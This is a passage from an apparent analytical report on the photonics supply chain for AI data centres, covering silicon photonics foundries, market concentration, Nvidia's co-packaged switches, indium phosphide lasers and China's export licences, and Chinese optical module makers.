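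Recent entrants show how long it takes to learn all this. STMicroelectronics had already worked on silicon photonics for telecoms, yet it took about three years to return to the technology. Taiwan's UMC licensed a photonic process from imec. In July 2026 it delivered its first mass-produced photonic wafers, to the chip designer SILITH, and expects to launch its own 300 mm platform in 2027. A company can buy part of the knowledge. But René Jonker of the French wafer maker Soitec warned the Eindhoven conference against confusing a demonstration with production. "It's something completely different if you have to do that millions of times," he said, according to Mereu.

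Even experienced producers can't convert an old factory quickly. Tower, which already has a working process and customers waiting, is reviving a plant at Arai, Japan, that has been closed since 2022. It expects the plant to be ready for 300 mm silicon photonics by late 2027, more than a year after the announcement, as James (2026) reports in *Tower Semiconductor revives shuttered Panasonic-era fab in $3 billion Japan photonics expansion*.

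Customers also cannot easily fall back on another large chipmaker. In 2023 Intel agreed to make 300 mm wafers in New Mexico for Tower's customers. In its results for the end of 2025, Tower Semiconductor (2026) reported that Intel no longer intended to make them. Tower sent the customers back to the Japanese factory where it had first qualified their processes.

### The producers in 2026

Tower and GlobalFoundries are the two foundries with published revenue from silicon photonics, and that revenue is growing fast at both. Tower's rose from $106 million in 2024 to $228 million in 2025, according to AlphaStreet (2026). The company is aiming for an annual rate of $1.1 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Globes' *Tower hiring 150 employees in Israel* (2026). At that rate, silicon photonics would bring in almost half of the revenue Tower expects for the quarter. GlobalFoundries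 expects about $500 million in 2026 and an annual rate of about $1 billion by the end of 2027, according to Johansen's *GlobalFoundries Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

GlobalFoundries grew partly by acquiring a competitor, Advanced Micro Foundry (AMF), in 2025. AMF was a silicon photonics foundry that had grown out of Singapore's public research agency. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, describes the combined company as the largest specialist foundry for silicon photonics by revenue, but Tower's chief executive, Russell Ellwanger, has called his own company "by far, the leader". Tower is ahead on the two companies' figures for late 2026, though it may not stay far ahead if GlobalFoundries meets its target for 2027.

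| Company | Main locations | Silicon photonics in 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | Israel, United States, Japan | Target of $1.1 billion a year in the fourth quarter | Arai plant ready in late 2027 |
| GlobalFoundries | United States, Singapore | About $500 million for the year | Roughly triple capacity during 2027 |
| TSMC | Taiwan | In mass production; revenue not published | Combine optics with its CoWoS packaging |
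| STMicroelectronics | France | Shipping in volume; revenue not published | Double the speed of each channel |
| UMC | Singapore | First mass-produced wafers in July | Own platform in 2027 |
| Intel | United States | Revenue not published | No published target |
| CanSemi | China | 300 mm line built | Move towards 45 nm |

These producers are spread over more countries than the makers of leading-edge processors, which supports part of the view that photonics will make AI chip production less concentrated. Counterpoint Research sees UMC's Singapore site as a selling point for customers who worry about relying on Taiwan. But the business is still tiny. Tower and GlobalFoundries together will earn about $1.6 billion a year from silicon photonics, less than 1% of world foundry revenue.

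Large buyers have already claimed much of the new capacity. As of February 2026, they had reserved or were reserving over 70% of Tower Semiconductor's planned silicon photonics capacity through 2028. In May, the company announced contracts worth $1.3 billion for 2027 with its largest customers, which it did not name (Tower Semiconductor, 2026). These customers had paid $290 million in advance and committed to even more wafers for 2028. By November, Tower was extending contracts through 2029.

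According to the February figures, 30% of Tower's planned capacity was still unreserved. Tower planned to have more than five times the capacity it had used at the end of 2025, so the unreserved share would be about one and a half times its entire output at that time. A newcomer can't count on getting it, however, because Tower expects its large customers to order more than they have reserved. GlobalFoundries has not published a comparable figure. It is working with more than 50 silicon photonics customers, including seven of the ten largest makers of optical modules, and is expanding in 2027 to meet demand it expects in 2028 and later.

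Prepayments help foundries add capacity, but the new capacity belongs to the same foundries. A small company with a new photonic processor has to compete for that capacity with module makers that can pay years in advance.

### How concentrated is the market?

No reliable public table of market shares exists, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index can't be calculated properly. *Global Silicon Photonics Wafer Foundry Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* puts the largest producer's share above 60%, which alone would put the index above 3,600. That estimate deserves little weight because the report's summary does not name the leader and still lists AMF separately from GlobalFoundries.

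The two published revenue figures allow a rough check. Suppose that Tower earns $1.1 billion a year, GlobalFoundries $500 million, and four other foundries $100 million each. The shares are then 55%, 25% and four times 5%, so the index is

55² + 25² + 4 × 5² = 3,750

The $100 million figures are guesses. But for the index to fall below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market, the other foundries would have to earn at least $1.25 billion in total, split among many small companies. If TSMC alone earned that much, the index would be about 3,700. The comparison also mixes a fourth-quarter rate for Tower with a full-year figure for GlobalFoundries, which probably makes Tower's lead look too large.

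The market for silicon photonics is therefore probably highly concentrated, though much less so than the market for leading-edge logic, which scores about 8,200. It also has different leaders. Neither Tower nor GlobalFoundries makes advanced processors, so buying photonic chips from them does not increase a buyer's reliance on TSMC.

### Nvidia's switches and TSMC

Co-packaged optics could change that. The two families of co-packaged switches that Nvidia announced in March 2025 are the clearest case of photonics extending the reach of companies that already dominate AI hardware.

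In a conventional switch, the electrical signal crosses the chip's package, a circuit board and a connector before it reaches the optical module. Nvidia puts the loss on this path at about 22 dB, so less than 1% of the signal's power arrives, and a processor in the module has to restore the signal. When the optical converter sits in the same package as the switch chip, the loss is about 4 dB, so about 40% of the power arrives. According to Nvidia, a connection that carries 1.6 trillion bits per second then needs 9 watts instead of 30.

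TSMC makes the converters with a technology called COUPE. It prints the photonic chip with a 65 nm process and the electronic chip that controls it with a much newer 7 nm-class process, then bonds one on top of the other. In Nvidia's Quantum-X switches, 18 of these converters surround each switch chip, which TSMC also makes. An older factory could print the photonic chip, but that chip is useful here only once TSMC has joined it to the electronic chip and the switch chip.

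Putting so many parts in one package makes defects expensive. If each converter has a 99% chance of working, the chance that all 18 work is 0.99¹⁸, or about 83%. With pluggable modules, the manufacturer would throw away only the bad one. Nvidia reduces the risk by grouping the converters in detachable sets of three, but a foundry that can make and test every part to a very high standard still has an advantage.

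| Task | Pluggable module | Nvidia's co-packaged switch |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the optics | Module maker | Nvidia and TSMC |
| Photonic chip | Tower, GlobalFoundries or another foundry | TSMC |
| Driver and amplifier chips | Often silicon germanium chips from specialist foundries | TSMC |
| Cleaning up the signal | Separate processor in the module | Switch chip |
| Joining electronic and photonic chips | Module maker or its contractor | TSMC |
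| Laser | Laser maker, inside the module | Laser maker, in a separate plug-in unit |
| Fibre attachment and assembly | Module maker | Contractors working to Nvidia's design |
| Sale to the data centre | Any of several module makers | Nvidia, as part of the switch |

Independent module makers lose nearly every task in the table. GlobalFoundries and Tower also lose work, including some of the silicon germanium chip production that both are spending heavily to expand. The last row may matter most to buyers, because pluggable modules follow shared standards that let a data-centre owner put one company's module into another company's switch and change supplier if the price rises. An owner of an Nvidia co-packaged switch has to use the optics Nvidia chose. TrendForce notes that companies have not agreed on common interfaces and packaging for co-packaged optics, so buyers can't yet mix suppliers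 as they do with pluggable modules.

The concentration index would be slow to reflect this. Suppose that half of the demand in the earlier example moved to converters from TSMC. TSMC would have 50%, Tower 27.5%, GlobalFoundries 12.5% and the four others 2.5% each. The index would fall slightly, from 3,750 to about 3,440, because a third large producer had joined the market. Yet buyers who already depend on TSMC for their processors would also depend on it for half of their optics. If 80% of demand moved, the index would rise to about 6,550.

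Competition between switch designers only partly reduces dependence on TSMC. Broadcom sells co-packaged switches that compete with Nvidia's, but its newest model also uses TSMC's COUPE technology.

There are several reasons to doubt a quick shift. Nvidia relies on about a dozen partners for lasers, fibres, connectors and assembly, so TSMC does not control the whole product. Pluggable modules still make up most of the market, and their makers are looking for a compromise. Photonics Online's *Tower Semiconductor And Innolight Advance High-Performance Near-Package Optics For AI Infrastructure* reports that Tower is working with the Chinese module maker InnoLight on optics that sit close to the switch chip but outside its package. This shortens the electrical path without giving the optics work to the company that packages the chip. Tower and GlobalFoundries also offer their own technology for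 co-packaged optics.

TSMC is bringing in another manufacturer for part of its packaging. Under a five-year, $2 billion agreement, GlobalFoundries will make silicon interposers, the densely wired bases used in CoWoS, in New York State from the first half of 2028. Johansen reports that TSMC will pay for part of the investment. The agreement gives TSMC's customers a source outside Taiwan for one component, but they will still buy the finished package through TSMC.

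### New production lines and public money

Q.ANT's line in Stuttgart is the best-known European attempt to manufacture photonic processors, but its output is tiny by commercial standards. Tower and the American chip designer Marvell had shipped more than five million photonic chips for long-distance and data-centre links by June 2026, according to Photonics Online's *Tower Semiconductor And Marvell Ship Over Five Million Coherent Photonic ICs*. If each of Q.ANT's wafers yielded 200 working chips, the line would take 25 years to make five million at its present 1,000 wafers a year, or two and a half years at the 10,000 it might reach. Q.ANT may not need such volumes to make money, because a photonic processor could sell for far more than a chip for an optical link, but it would need them to change who supplies the world's data centres.

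Lithium niobate also makes it harder to use existing factories. Lithium can contaminate transistors, so chipmakers are usually reluctant to run these wafers through the machines they use for electronic chips.

SMART Photonics is helping to build a factory in Eindhoven that should be larger than a research line. "This is not a pilot line," Johan Feenstra, the company's chief executive, told the conference. The factory is due in 2027 and will handle six-inch wafers of indium phosphide. SMART Photonics is also working with GlobalFoundries to combine that material with silicon, and with the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn. It may therefore reach part of its market through companies that are already large.

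The Netherlands is also building pilot lines as part of PIXEurope, a project worth about €380 million that the EU and national governments fund together. Pilot lines let companies test designs and make small batches before they commit to a factory. They help start-ups that can't reserve capacity at Tower, but they don't replace a commercial supplier.

In Belgium, the start-up Thema Foundries plans to convert the country's last chip factory, which was designed for gallium nitride power chips, to photonics. This is the kind of reuse that the spreading view predicts, but no output has been published so far. MERICS notes that even a Chinese research line, CHIPX in Wuxi, can process 12,000 six-inch wafers a year, more than similar lines in Europe.

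Much larger sums are going to the established foundries. The US Commerce Department agreed to redirect $955 million of GlobalFoundries' existing subsidy to silicon photonics, silicon germanium and advanced packaging. In July 2026 it also signed a letter of intent for $300 million more for silicon photonics, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. The US government will own about 7% of GlobalFoundries once all the related agreements are complete. Japan's government is giving Tower $1 billion in grants for its expansion there, according to Constantin (2026) in *Tower Semiconductor puts $3bn into Japan*.

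These subsidies spread factories across countries more than they spread ownership. Having Tower's wafers made nearby helps a Japanese ministry that worries about shipping interruptions, but it does very little for a module maker that wants a third company to negotiate with. Governments also gain influence over the suppliers they subsidize, and in the American case a shareholding, so production could spread to more countries while a few companies and their government sponsors still control it.

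### The wafers underneath

Photonic foundries also share suppliers. The most important one for silicon photonics is Soitec, the leading maker of SOI wafers. Soitec starts with two silicon wafers, one of them coated with glass. It fires hydrogen ions to a precise depth in the coated wafer, then bonds that wafer face down onto the other. When Soitec heats the pair, the hydrogen forms tiny bubbles and the coated wafer splits at that depth. This leaves a thin, even layer of silicon on the glass, and Soitec can reuse the rest of the wafer that split.

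The wafers are hard to replace because that layer is so even. A 1 nm error in thickness shifts a ring's wavelength at least as much as a 1 nm error in width, and the foundry can't correct an uneven wafer by etching. Soitec has licensed its method to Shin-Etsu in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan and Simgui in Shanghai, so customers have other possible suppliers. No public figures show how much photonic-grade material each licensee sells. If Soitec stopped deliveries, the licensees could probably replace some of the supply, but foundries would have to test and approve the new wafers before using them in volume.

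Manufacturers make thin-film lithium niobate by a similar process of implanting, bonding and splitting, but the crystal is more brittle than silicon and expands differently when heated. Production is much smaller, and the main commercial supplier for years has been NanoLN of Jinan, China. A European production line that bought its wafers from NanoLN would avoid relying on TSMC and ASML but would depend on a Chinese company for its starting material.

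Soitec wants to supply an alternative. Jonker told the Eindhoven conference that future chips would combine silicon, lithium niobate and indium phosphide, and that Soitec could provide thin layers of such materials on a silicon base that existing factories can process. If it succeeds, European lithium niobate producers would have a nearby supplier. Soitec, the leading supplier of wafers for silicon photonics, would also become an important supplier for lithium niobate photonics, the main alternative to silicon.

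## Lasers and indium phosphide

A silicon photonic chip can guide, split and modulate light, but another material has to produce the light. A semiconductor emits light when an electron drops to a lower energy level and releases the energy difference as a photon. In silicon, the two levels also differ in momentum, and a photon carries almost none. The electron can emit a photon only if a vibration of the crystal accounts for the momentum difference at the same moment, and it usually loses its energy as heat first. In indium phosphide (InP) and gallium arsenide (GaAs), the two levels match in momentum, so electrons emit photons readily.

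The size of the energy drop, the band gap, sets the colour of the light:

wavelength in nanometres ≈ 1,240 ÷ band gap in electronvolts

Silicon has a band gap of 1.12 electronvolts, so it absorbs light with a wavelength below about 1,100 nm and transmits longer wavelengths. Data links use 1,310 and 1,550 nm, which pass easily through both silicon and glass fibre. Pure indium phosphide (InP) would emit at about 925 nm, which is too short. Laser makers use it as a base for thin crystal layers that mix indium, gallium, arsenic and phosphorus and emit at the right wavelengths. The atoms in these layers can have the same spacing as those in InP. The spacing in silicon differs by about 8%, so layers grown directly on silicon fill with defects that ruin a laser.

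### From zinc ore to laser module

The supply chain starts with zinc and tin smelters, which produce indium as a by-product. *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026) compares indium to the dregs left over from making tofu. A higher indium price brings little extra supply because nobody builds a zinc smelter to get indium.

Lasers need very little indium, however. A finished two-inch InP wafer contains about 2.7 grams. Zhou cites a projection by Yole Group that demand in 2026 will equal at most 3 million two-inch wafers, which would contain about 8 tonnes of indium. The world refines roughly 1,000 tonnes a year, mostly for display screens. Even if wafer makers lost nine-tenths of each crystal in cutting and polishing, they would need only 80 tonnes. Smelters outside China produce about 300 tonnes, or 30% of the world's supply. China's share of indium mining and smelting therefore gives it less leverage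 than it appears to, and the later production steps are harder to replace.

Smelters deliver indium that is 95% to 99% pure, but InP crystals need 99.9999%. Zhou reports that two Japanese companies, Dowa and JX, dominate production of this grade, although nearly all the metal they purify comes from China. China therefore relies largely on Japan for high-purity indium. This dependence may be shrinking, since a Chinese affiliate of the wafer maker AXT began refining high-purity indium in 2026.

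To make wafers, or substrates, producers melt InP at about 1,060 degrees Celsius under high pressure to keep the phosphorus from boiling away. The melt cools slowly into a single crystal, which they saw into discs. Sumitomo Electric of Japan and AXT, an American company that manufactures in China, together make almost 80% of the world's InP substrates, and JX makes about 10%, according to Creamer Media's *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*.

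Reactors then grow the laser's crystal layers, some only a few nanometres thick, by passing gases over the hot wafer. One of these gases, trimethylindium, supplies the indium. Laser makers do much of this work themselves, but Britain's IQE and Taiwan's LandMark and VPEC sell epiwafers, which are wafers with the layers already in place.

Aixtron, a German company, is a leading maker of the reactors. Its customers include Chinese laser makers, so China depends on foreign equipment at this step too. Aixtron's new orders rose from €124 million to €275 million in a year, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Aixtron Q3 exceeds expectations*, but these orders include machines for other products, such as power chips.

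The laser maker etches a fine grating into the layers so that the laser emits a single wavelength, then cuts the wafer into chips and tests them. Finally, an assembler mounts each chip on a base that draws heat away, adds a lens and usually an isolator to block reflected light, and aligns the beam with a fibre or a photonic chip.

| Step | Main suppliers | Main places of production |
|---|---|---|
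| Indium metal | Zinc and tin smelters | China |
| High-purity indium | Dowa, JX | Japan |
| Substrates | Sumitomo Electric, AXT, JX | Japan, China |
| Crystal layers | Laser makers; IQE, LandMark, VPEC | United States, Britain, Taiwan |
| Laser chips | Lumentum, Coherent | United States, Japan, Sweden |
| Packaged light source | Laser makers, module makers and contractors | Thailand, Malaysia, China |

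The market for substrates is about as concentrated as the market for high-bandwidth memory. If Sumitomo and AXT each hold 40%, JX holds 10% and a single Chinese company holds the rest, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 3,400. Counted by factory location, Japan and China each have about half the market, and the index is 5,000. AXT has its headquarters in the United States, but this does not help American buyers much, because its wafers need a Chinese export licence.

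### Why output grows slowly

InP is brittle, and large crystals easily develop dislocations (misaligned rows of atoms), so wafers have stayed small. Silicon foundries use 12-inch wafers, but in 2026 makers grow 80% of InP lasers on two-, three- or four-inch wafers, according to Yole Group's analysts in Compound Semiconductor's *A seismic shift in the supply chain*. Coherent already runs a six-inch production line.

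Moving from four-inch to six-inch wafers multiplies the area by (6 ÷ 4)² = 2.25, but output rises that much only if the same share of the lasers works. Suppose a wafer goes through crystal regrowth, surface protection and testing, and 90% of the lasers survive each step on a four-inch wafer. The overall yield is then 0.9³, or 73%. If only 75% survive each step on a six-inch wafer, the yield falls to 42%, and the wafer produces just 30% more working lasers than the four-inch one.

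A laser maker also can't switch substrate suppliers immediately, because it has to build lasers on the new supplier's wafers and test how long they last before it ships any to customers. Coherent buys mainly from AXT, and Lumentum mainly from Sumitomo and JX. Creamer Media quotes an industry source who doubts that either laser maker will switch quickly.

Money is a smaller obstacle. The Chinese producer Yunnan Germanium plans to spend only $28 million to raise its capacity to 450,000 wafers a year, about three times what its substrate subsidiary makes now. JX's programme would cost up to $755 million, about a fortieth of the cost of a leading-edge chip factory. A newcomer can afford the furnaces but needs two to three years to get a plant running and more time to win customers' approval.

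### China's export licences

On 4 February 2025, China began requiring a licence for every export of indium phosphide. The rule also covers trimethylindium, the related gas triethylindium and the technology for producing these materials, so it affects both the substrate and the layers on top. China's exports of indium fell by about two-thirds over the next 14 months compared with the same period a year earlier, and exports to the United States fell by 77%, according to customs data in Aaj TV's *White House gets small rare earth win* (2026).

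The rule requires export licences, and slow approval can have an effect similar to a ban. AXT needs a licence for each customer order. *AXT Subsidiary Receives Export Permits for Indium Phosphide* (2025) reports that the company's Beijing subsidiary received its first licences in June 2025, four months after the rule took effect. That autumn, approvals were taking about 60 business days. The licences arrived unevenly, as the company's InP sales show.

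| Quarter | AXT's InP revenue, $ million | Licences and sales |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 3.6 | First export licences in June |
| Q3 2025 | 13.1 | Licences for several large orders |
| Q4 2025 | 8.0 | Fewer licences than AXT expected |
| Q1 2026 | 13.6 | North America only 1% of total revenue |
| Q2 2026 | 30.7 | China more than half of total revenue |
| Q3 2026 | 54.3 | Sales to Chinese laser makers rise strongly |

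AXT's recovery owes much to customers in China, who need no licence. Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP* reports that the company expects China to account for 40% to 60% of future revenue. North America's share fell from 10% in late 2024 to 1% a year later. That drop overstates how much supply American laser makers lost, because some AXT wafers reach them through Asian companies that add the crystal layers. But the same licence delays disrupted two of those companies, LandMark and VPEC.

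The rule therefore favours buyers in China, whether or not Beijing intended this, but it does not clearly favour Chinese sellers. Yunnan Germanium also needs approval to export, and a source at a large Chinese producer told Reuters there was no evidence that officials preferred domestic companies to AXT. Chinese laser makers still cannot get all the wafers they want. AXT was rationing its supplies to them in November 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*.

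Estimates of the price rise differ, mainly over what wafers cost before the controls. Creamer Media reports that the price of a six-inch wafer has risen 250% since the controls began, to $5,000. The Next Web's *China tightens indium phosphide checks as AI demand climbs* puts the starting price at about $1,400. In Compound Semiconductor's *AI optics*, Yole Group reports a rise of only about 70% between 2024 and 2026, to roughly $4,000, which implies a starting price of about $2,350. AXT has gained from the shortage, which its own licence problems helped to cause. Its gross margin rose from 22% to 56% in the year to September 2026, partly because of higher prices.

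Laser makers can bear these prices. Yole Group forecasts 2031 revenue of $1.09 billion for substrates and about $30 billion for the laser and modulator chips used in AI data centres, so the wafer would account for less than 4% of the chips' value. Doubling wafer prices would barely change the price of a data centre. A shortage of wafers does far more damage, because one missing laser can leave an expensive switch or optical module unfinished.

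### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In May 2026, Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, travelled to China with President Trump's business delegation, partly to complain about the delays. After the summit, the White House said that China would address American concerns about shortages of several minerals, and for the first time it named indium. Beijing's statements did not mention the agreement (S&P Global, 2026). China approved a new batch of InP exports later that month, but industry sources said the relief was limited (Han, 2026, *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply*).

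Trump and Xi made no progress on mineral controls when they met again in September, according to Fulco's *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*. Another summit followed in Shenzhen in November. On 24 November, China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The suspension does not cover InP, which was never part of the ban, so exporters still need a licence for each InP order.

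Other parts of the trade truce, including tariff relief and a pause on further rare-earth controls, expire on 10 January. The two presidents are due to meet in Florida in December. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China considers Washington's November chip rules a breach of the truce and has threatened countermeasures. Slowing InP licences would be an easy countermeasure because Beijing would not have to announce anything. American technology companies have warned the White House that China could ban InP exports if Washington bars Chinese optical modules, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026).

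### Lumentum, Coherent and Nvidia

China has much less control over lasers than over substrates. The two leading producers, Coherent and Lumentum, are American, and Zhou estimates that together they hold more than 80% of the market for high-end InP chips. Reuters gives Coherent alone 40% of the market for InP optical components. If Lumentum has a similar share, the two companies contribute about 3,200 points to the concentration index, not counting rivals such as Broadcom and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric.

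Neither Lumentum nor Coherent can keep up with its orders. *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026) reports that Lumentum's supply was 30% below what its customers wanted in July 2026, which means it would have to produce 43% more to meet their orders. Its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said he did not believe the two companies together could satisfy Nvidia and their other customers. Sellers have reasons to describe their products as scarce, but customers have already bought Lumentum's output through 2028, even though the company is quadrupling production.

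In March 2026, Nvidia announced investments of $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent. The effect on competition depends on who gets the extra lasers. If the companies sell them to any customer, Nvidia's money also helps its rivals. But both companies are short of capacity, so if Nvidia has first claim on the lasers, rival designers of AI systems may have to wait, even when they have a good processor and a foundry to make it.

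The laser makers are reserving supplies in turn. In July, Lumentum agreed to prepay AXT $43.5 million for wafer capacity, with a second payment of the same size later, under a contract that lasts until the end of 2031. Coherent prepaid $25.4 million under its own agreement, and a Chinese customer prepaid $22.3 million. Lumentum's contract makes it less reliant on Sumitomo and JX but more exposed to Chinese licensing, because AXT's furnaces are in Beijing and a prepayment doesn't guarantee an export licence.

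Smaller laser makers are in a weaker position, since they may be unable to pay years ahead. Sumitomo is not an easy alternative for them, because it uses much of its substrate output itself. Nokia, a large customer of Lumentum, chose to make more of its own lasers. It acquired the InP producer Infinera in 2025 and has since bought a factory in Arizona from the chipmaker NXP to convert to InP. Lumentum has also taken over a factory in North Carolina from Qorvo, which makes radio chips. Companies are reusing older factories for lasers, much as the spreading view predicts for photonic chips, but the new owners already made lasers.

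### Whether the shortage is temporary

Yole Group concludes that the usable supply of substrates in 2026 covers only part of demand, although producers' nominal capacity is about twice demand. Some wafers fail to meet the specification, others wait for export licences, and customers have already reserved much of the remainder. Yole Group expects the industry to take two to three years to catch up, which means late 2028 or 2029.

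This gap is sensitive to yield. Suppose that demand is 100 units and nominal capacity is 200. If 60% of the wafers are good enough and 75% of those can be shipped, 90 units reach customers, 10 short of demand. Raising the share of good wafers from 60% to 67% would close the gap without any new furnaces. Poor yields on new six-inch lines could just as easily widen it.

Yole Group's method probably overstates the physical shortage because it subtracts wafers under long-term contracts from supply. New buyers can't get those wafers, but they still become lasers. Zhou's estimate that supply falls more than 70% short of demand is even harder to accept. It compares effective capacity of 750,000 two-inch wafers with demand for 2.6 to 3 million, yet Lumentum was only 30% short of lasers. Some of that demand may consist of duplicate orders, since buyers often order the same goods from several suppliers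 during a shortage.

Producers are expanding fast:

| Producer | Plan | Where AXT and its rivals make the wafers |
|---|---|---|
| AXT | Double capacity in 2026 and again in 2027 | China |
| Sumitomo Electric | Triple output between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2028 | Japan |
| JX | Increase capacity seven to ten times | Japan |
| Vital Materials | Add 3 million substrates a year by 2029 | China |

These plans would relieve the shortage without making the market much less concentrated. Starting from the earlier market shares, if output quadruples at AXT, triples at Sumitomo and the small Chinese producers, and rises sevenfold at JX, total output would grow almost fourfold, but the concentration index would fall only from 3,400 to about 3,200. Japan and China would still each have half of production. This estimate excludes Vital, a Chinese company whose project alone could supply the world's entire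 2026 demand, even if all its wafers were only two inches across. If Vital succeeds, the number of large suppliers will rise, and so will the share of wafers that need a Chinese export licence. AXT's expansion also strengthens China's position. The company raised about $632 million from investors in April 2026, largely to expand its Beijing subsidiary.

Demand is growing too. If it rises by 50% a year, the rate Feenstra gave for lasers at the Eindhoven conference, a supplier that is 30% short today has to increase its output by about 69% a year to catch up in three years. AXT's plan to double each year is fast enough, but Sumitomo's plan amounts to only about 32% a year.

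Nobody knows how long such growth will last. In late October 2026, Yole Group forecast that sales of unpackaged InP and GaAs chips for AI optics would reach $43.5 billion in 2031. Five weeks later, it cut its forecast to about $30 billion. The whole reduction came from links inside the rack, the cabinet that holds a group of processors. Its forecast for those links fell from about $36 billion to $22 billion, while its forecast for all longer links rose slightly. The market for lasers inside the rack hardly exists yet, since most links there still use copper. If it develops later than suppliers expect, the shortage could turn into a surplus.

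The collapse of the last boom, in telecoms, helps explain why laser makers now want large customers to pay in advance. Lumentum's predecessor, JDS Uniphase, lost about $56 billion in its 2001 financial year, mostly from writing down companies it had bought during that boom.

The shortage therefore looks temporary, probably ending around 2029, but the dependence could last longer. More furnaces and better yields can end the wafer shortage without removing the need for a Chinese licence. Most of the new wafer and laser capacity also belongs to companies that already lead the market. Newer producers could change this, including SMART Photonics and the Chinese company Vertilite, which plans to spend about $750 million on an InP laser site in Changzhou.

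### Gallium arsenide and other alternatives

Gallium arsenide is the most established alternative. Manufacturers use it to make vertical-cavity surface-emitting lasers (VCSELs), which shine upwards from the surface of the chip and are cheap to test before the wafer is cut. They usually emit at 850 nm and can carry data for up to about 100 metres. Silicon absorbs light at that wavelength, so these VCSELs cannot supply the light for an ordinary silicon photonic chip. But they can replace both the laser and the silicon modulator, because switching their current encodes the data directly.

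Yole Group expects links inside the rack to account for 74% of chip sales in 2031, and these links are only a few metres long, so the 100-metre limit would not affect them. Its analysts accept that VCSELs could take some sales from co-packaged optics based on silicon photonics, but they still expect three InP products to bring in 82% of sales. InP has an advantage where designers want to send several wavelengths through one fibre or feed many channels from one powerful laser.

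GaAs would also widen the choice of manufacturers. Six-inch wafers with GaAs crystal layers are widely available, and several foundries make the devices, led by Taiwan's WIN Semiconductors. But China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, and it has required licences for GaAs exports since August 2023. AXT makes its GaAs wafers in China as well. Switching from InP to GaAs would therefore do more to relieve the shortage than to reduce dependence on China.

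GaAs lasers can reach 1,310 nm if the maker embeds quantum dots, tiny islands of indium arsenide, in the crystal. Their light passes through silicon, and they tolerate heat and crystal defects better than ordinary lasers. The Japanese company QD Laser already sells them. To replace the InP lasers in co-packaged optics, they would have to become much more powerful and prove reliable in large numbers.

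Buyers can also use less InP. A conventional optical module with eight channels has eight InP lasers, each with its own modulator. A silicon photonic module can split the light of two or four lasers among all eight channels. Soitec's plan to put thin layers of InP on a cheaper base would further reduce the InP needed for each laser. For links of a metre or two, operators can keep using copper, though it uses more power and puts tighter limits on where they place the processors. Creamer Media and The Next Web say InP has no substitute, which is nearly true for links between racks but overstated for links inside them.

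### What photonic processors would need

Photonic processors have almost no effect on the demand for InP today because so few exist. If they became widely used with their present designs, they could need far more lasers than the links between GPUs do. Lightmatter's 2025 processor uses 1.6 watts of light, which would take at least six of the 300-milliwatt lasers designed for co-packaged optics. About 60 of these processors match one Nvidia Rubin GPU at 16-bit precision, so replacing a single GPU would take about 360 of these lasers. One GPU's share of the optical links in a cluster today needs a few dozen lasers at most, and most of those are less powerful.

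Better photonic processors should get more computing out of each watt of light, so the figure of 360, which comes from an early device, is not a permanent requirement. But the processors would also need their own optical links to exchange data with one another.

Photonic processors can use a wider range of lasers than optical links can, because their light does not have to travel through long fibres. A processor built from silicon still needs a wavelength above 1,100 nm, so it will probably use InP lasers. Q.ANT's processors use lithium niobate, which is transparent to much shorter wavelengths, so they could in principle use GaAs lasers. Microsoft's optical computer uses LEDs instead of lasers. Designs like these could avoid the InP shortage, but they have not yet matched the computing speed of silicon photonic processors.

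## Chinese optical modules in American data centers

American companies design most of the world's AI processors and companies in allied countries make them, so Washington can restrict what China buys. But the United States depends on China for optical modules. Chinese companies supply most of the world's data-centre modules, and American cloud companies are their main customers. When the US government considered banning new models of Chinese optical modules in 2026, some of the strongest opposition came from American technology companies.

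### InnoLight and Eoptolink

The two largest module makers are Zhongji InnoLight, which operates mainly from Suzhou, and Eoptolink, which is based in Chengdu. Their main products carry 800 billion bits per second (800G) or 1.6 trillion (1.6T), and the industry is preparing to move to 3.2T. Both companies depend on American suppliers for important parts, including signal-processing chips from Marvell and Broadcom. Their strength is assembling modules cheaply, in large numbers and with few defects.

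The research firm LightCounting puts 2025 sales of Ethernet modules for data links at about $23.8 billion, according to Caijing's *美国拟禁止进口中国新款光模块，影响几何？* (2026). InnoLight's core customers are Nvidia, Google, Meta and Amazon, and about 62% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 came from the United States. Eoptolink sells almost entirely to large North American cloud companies. It earned 96% of its 2025 revenue abroad, as Yicai reports in *“禁令”传闻下的光模块巨震* (2026).

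Estimates of Nvidia's reliance on the two companies conflict, though both put the Chinese share above half. Yicai reports that InnoLight alone supplies about 80% of Nvidia's 800G modules, while the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide puts the combined share of InnoLight and Eoptolink at roughly 60%.

Many of these modules no longer come from China. InnoLight has been expanding in Thailand and Malaysia since 2024, and Eoptolink also has a plant in Thailand. By 2025 InnoLight's factories outside China could meet American demand on their own, according to 半导体产业纵横's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*. The effect of any American ban therefore depends heavily on what counts as a Chinese module.

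### What the market-share figures measure

The same question helps explain why estimates of China's share range from 56% to more than 70%.

| Figure | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | Output of optical modules | I-Connect007 |
| About two-thirds | Supply by Chinese companies | Counterpoint Research |
| More than 70% | Chinese companies' share of 800G and 1.6T modules | Yicai |
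| About 27% | InnoLight's share of data-centre modules | Electronics360 |

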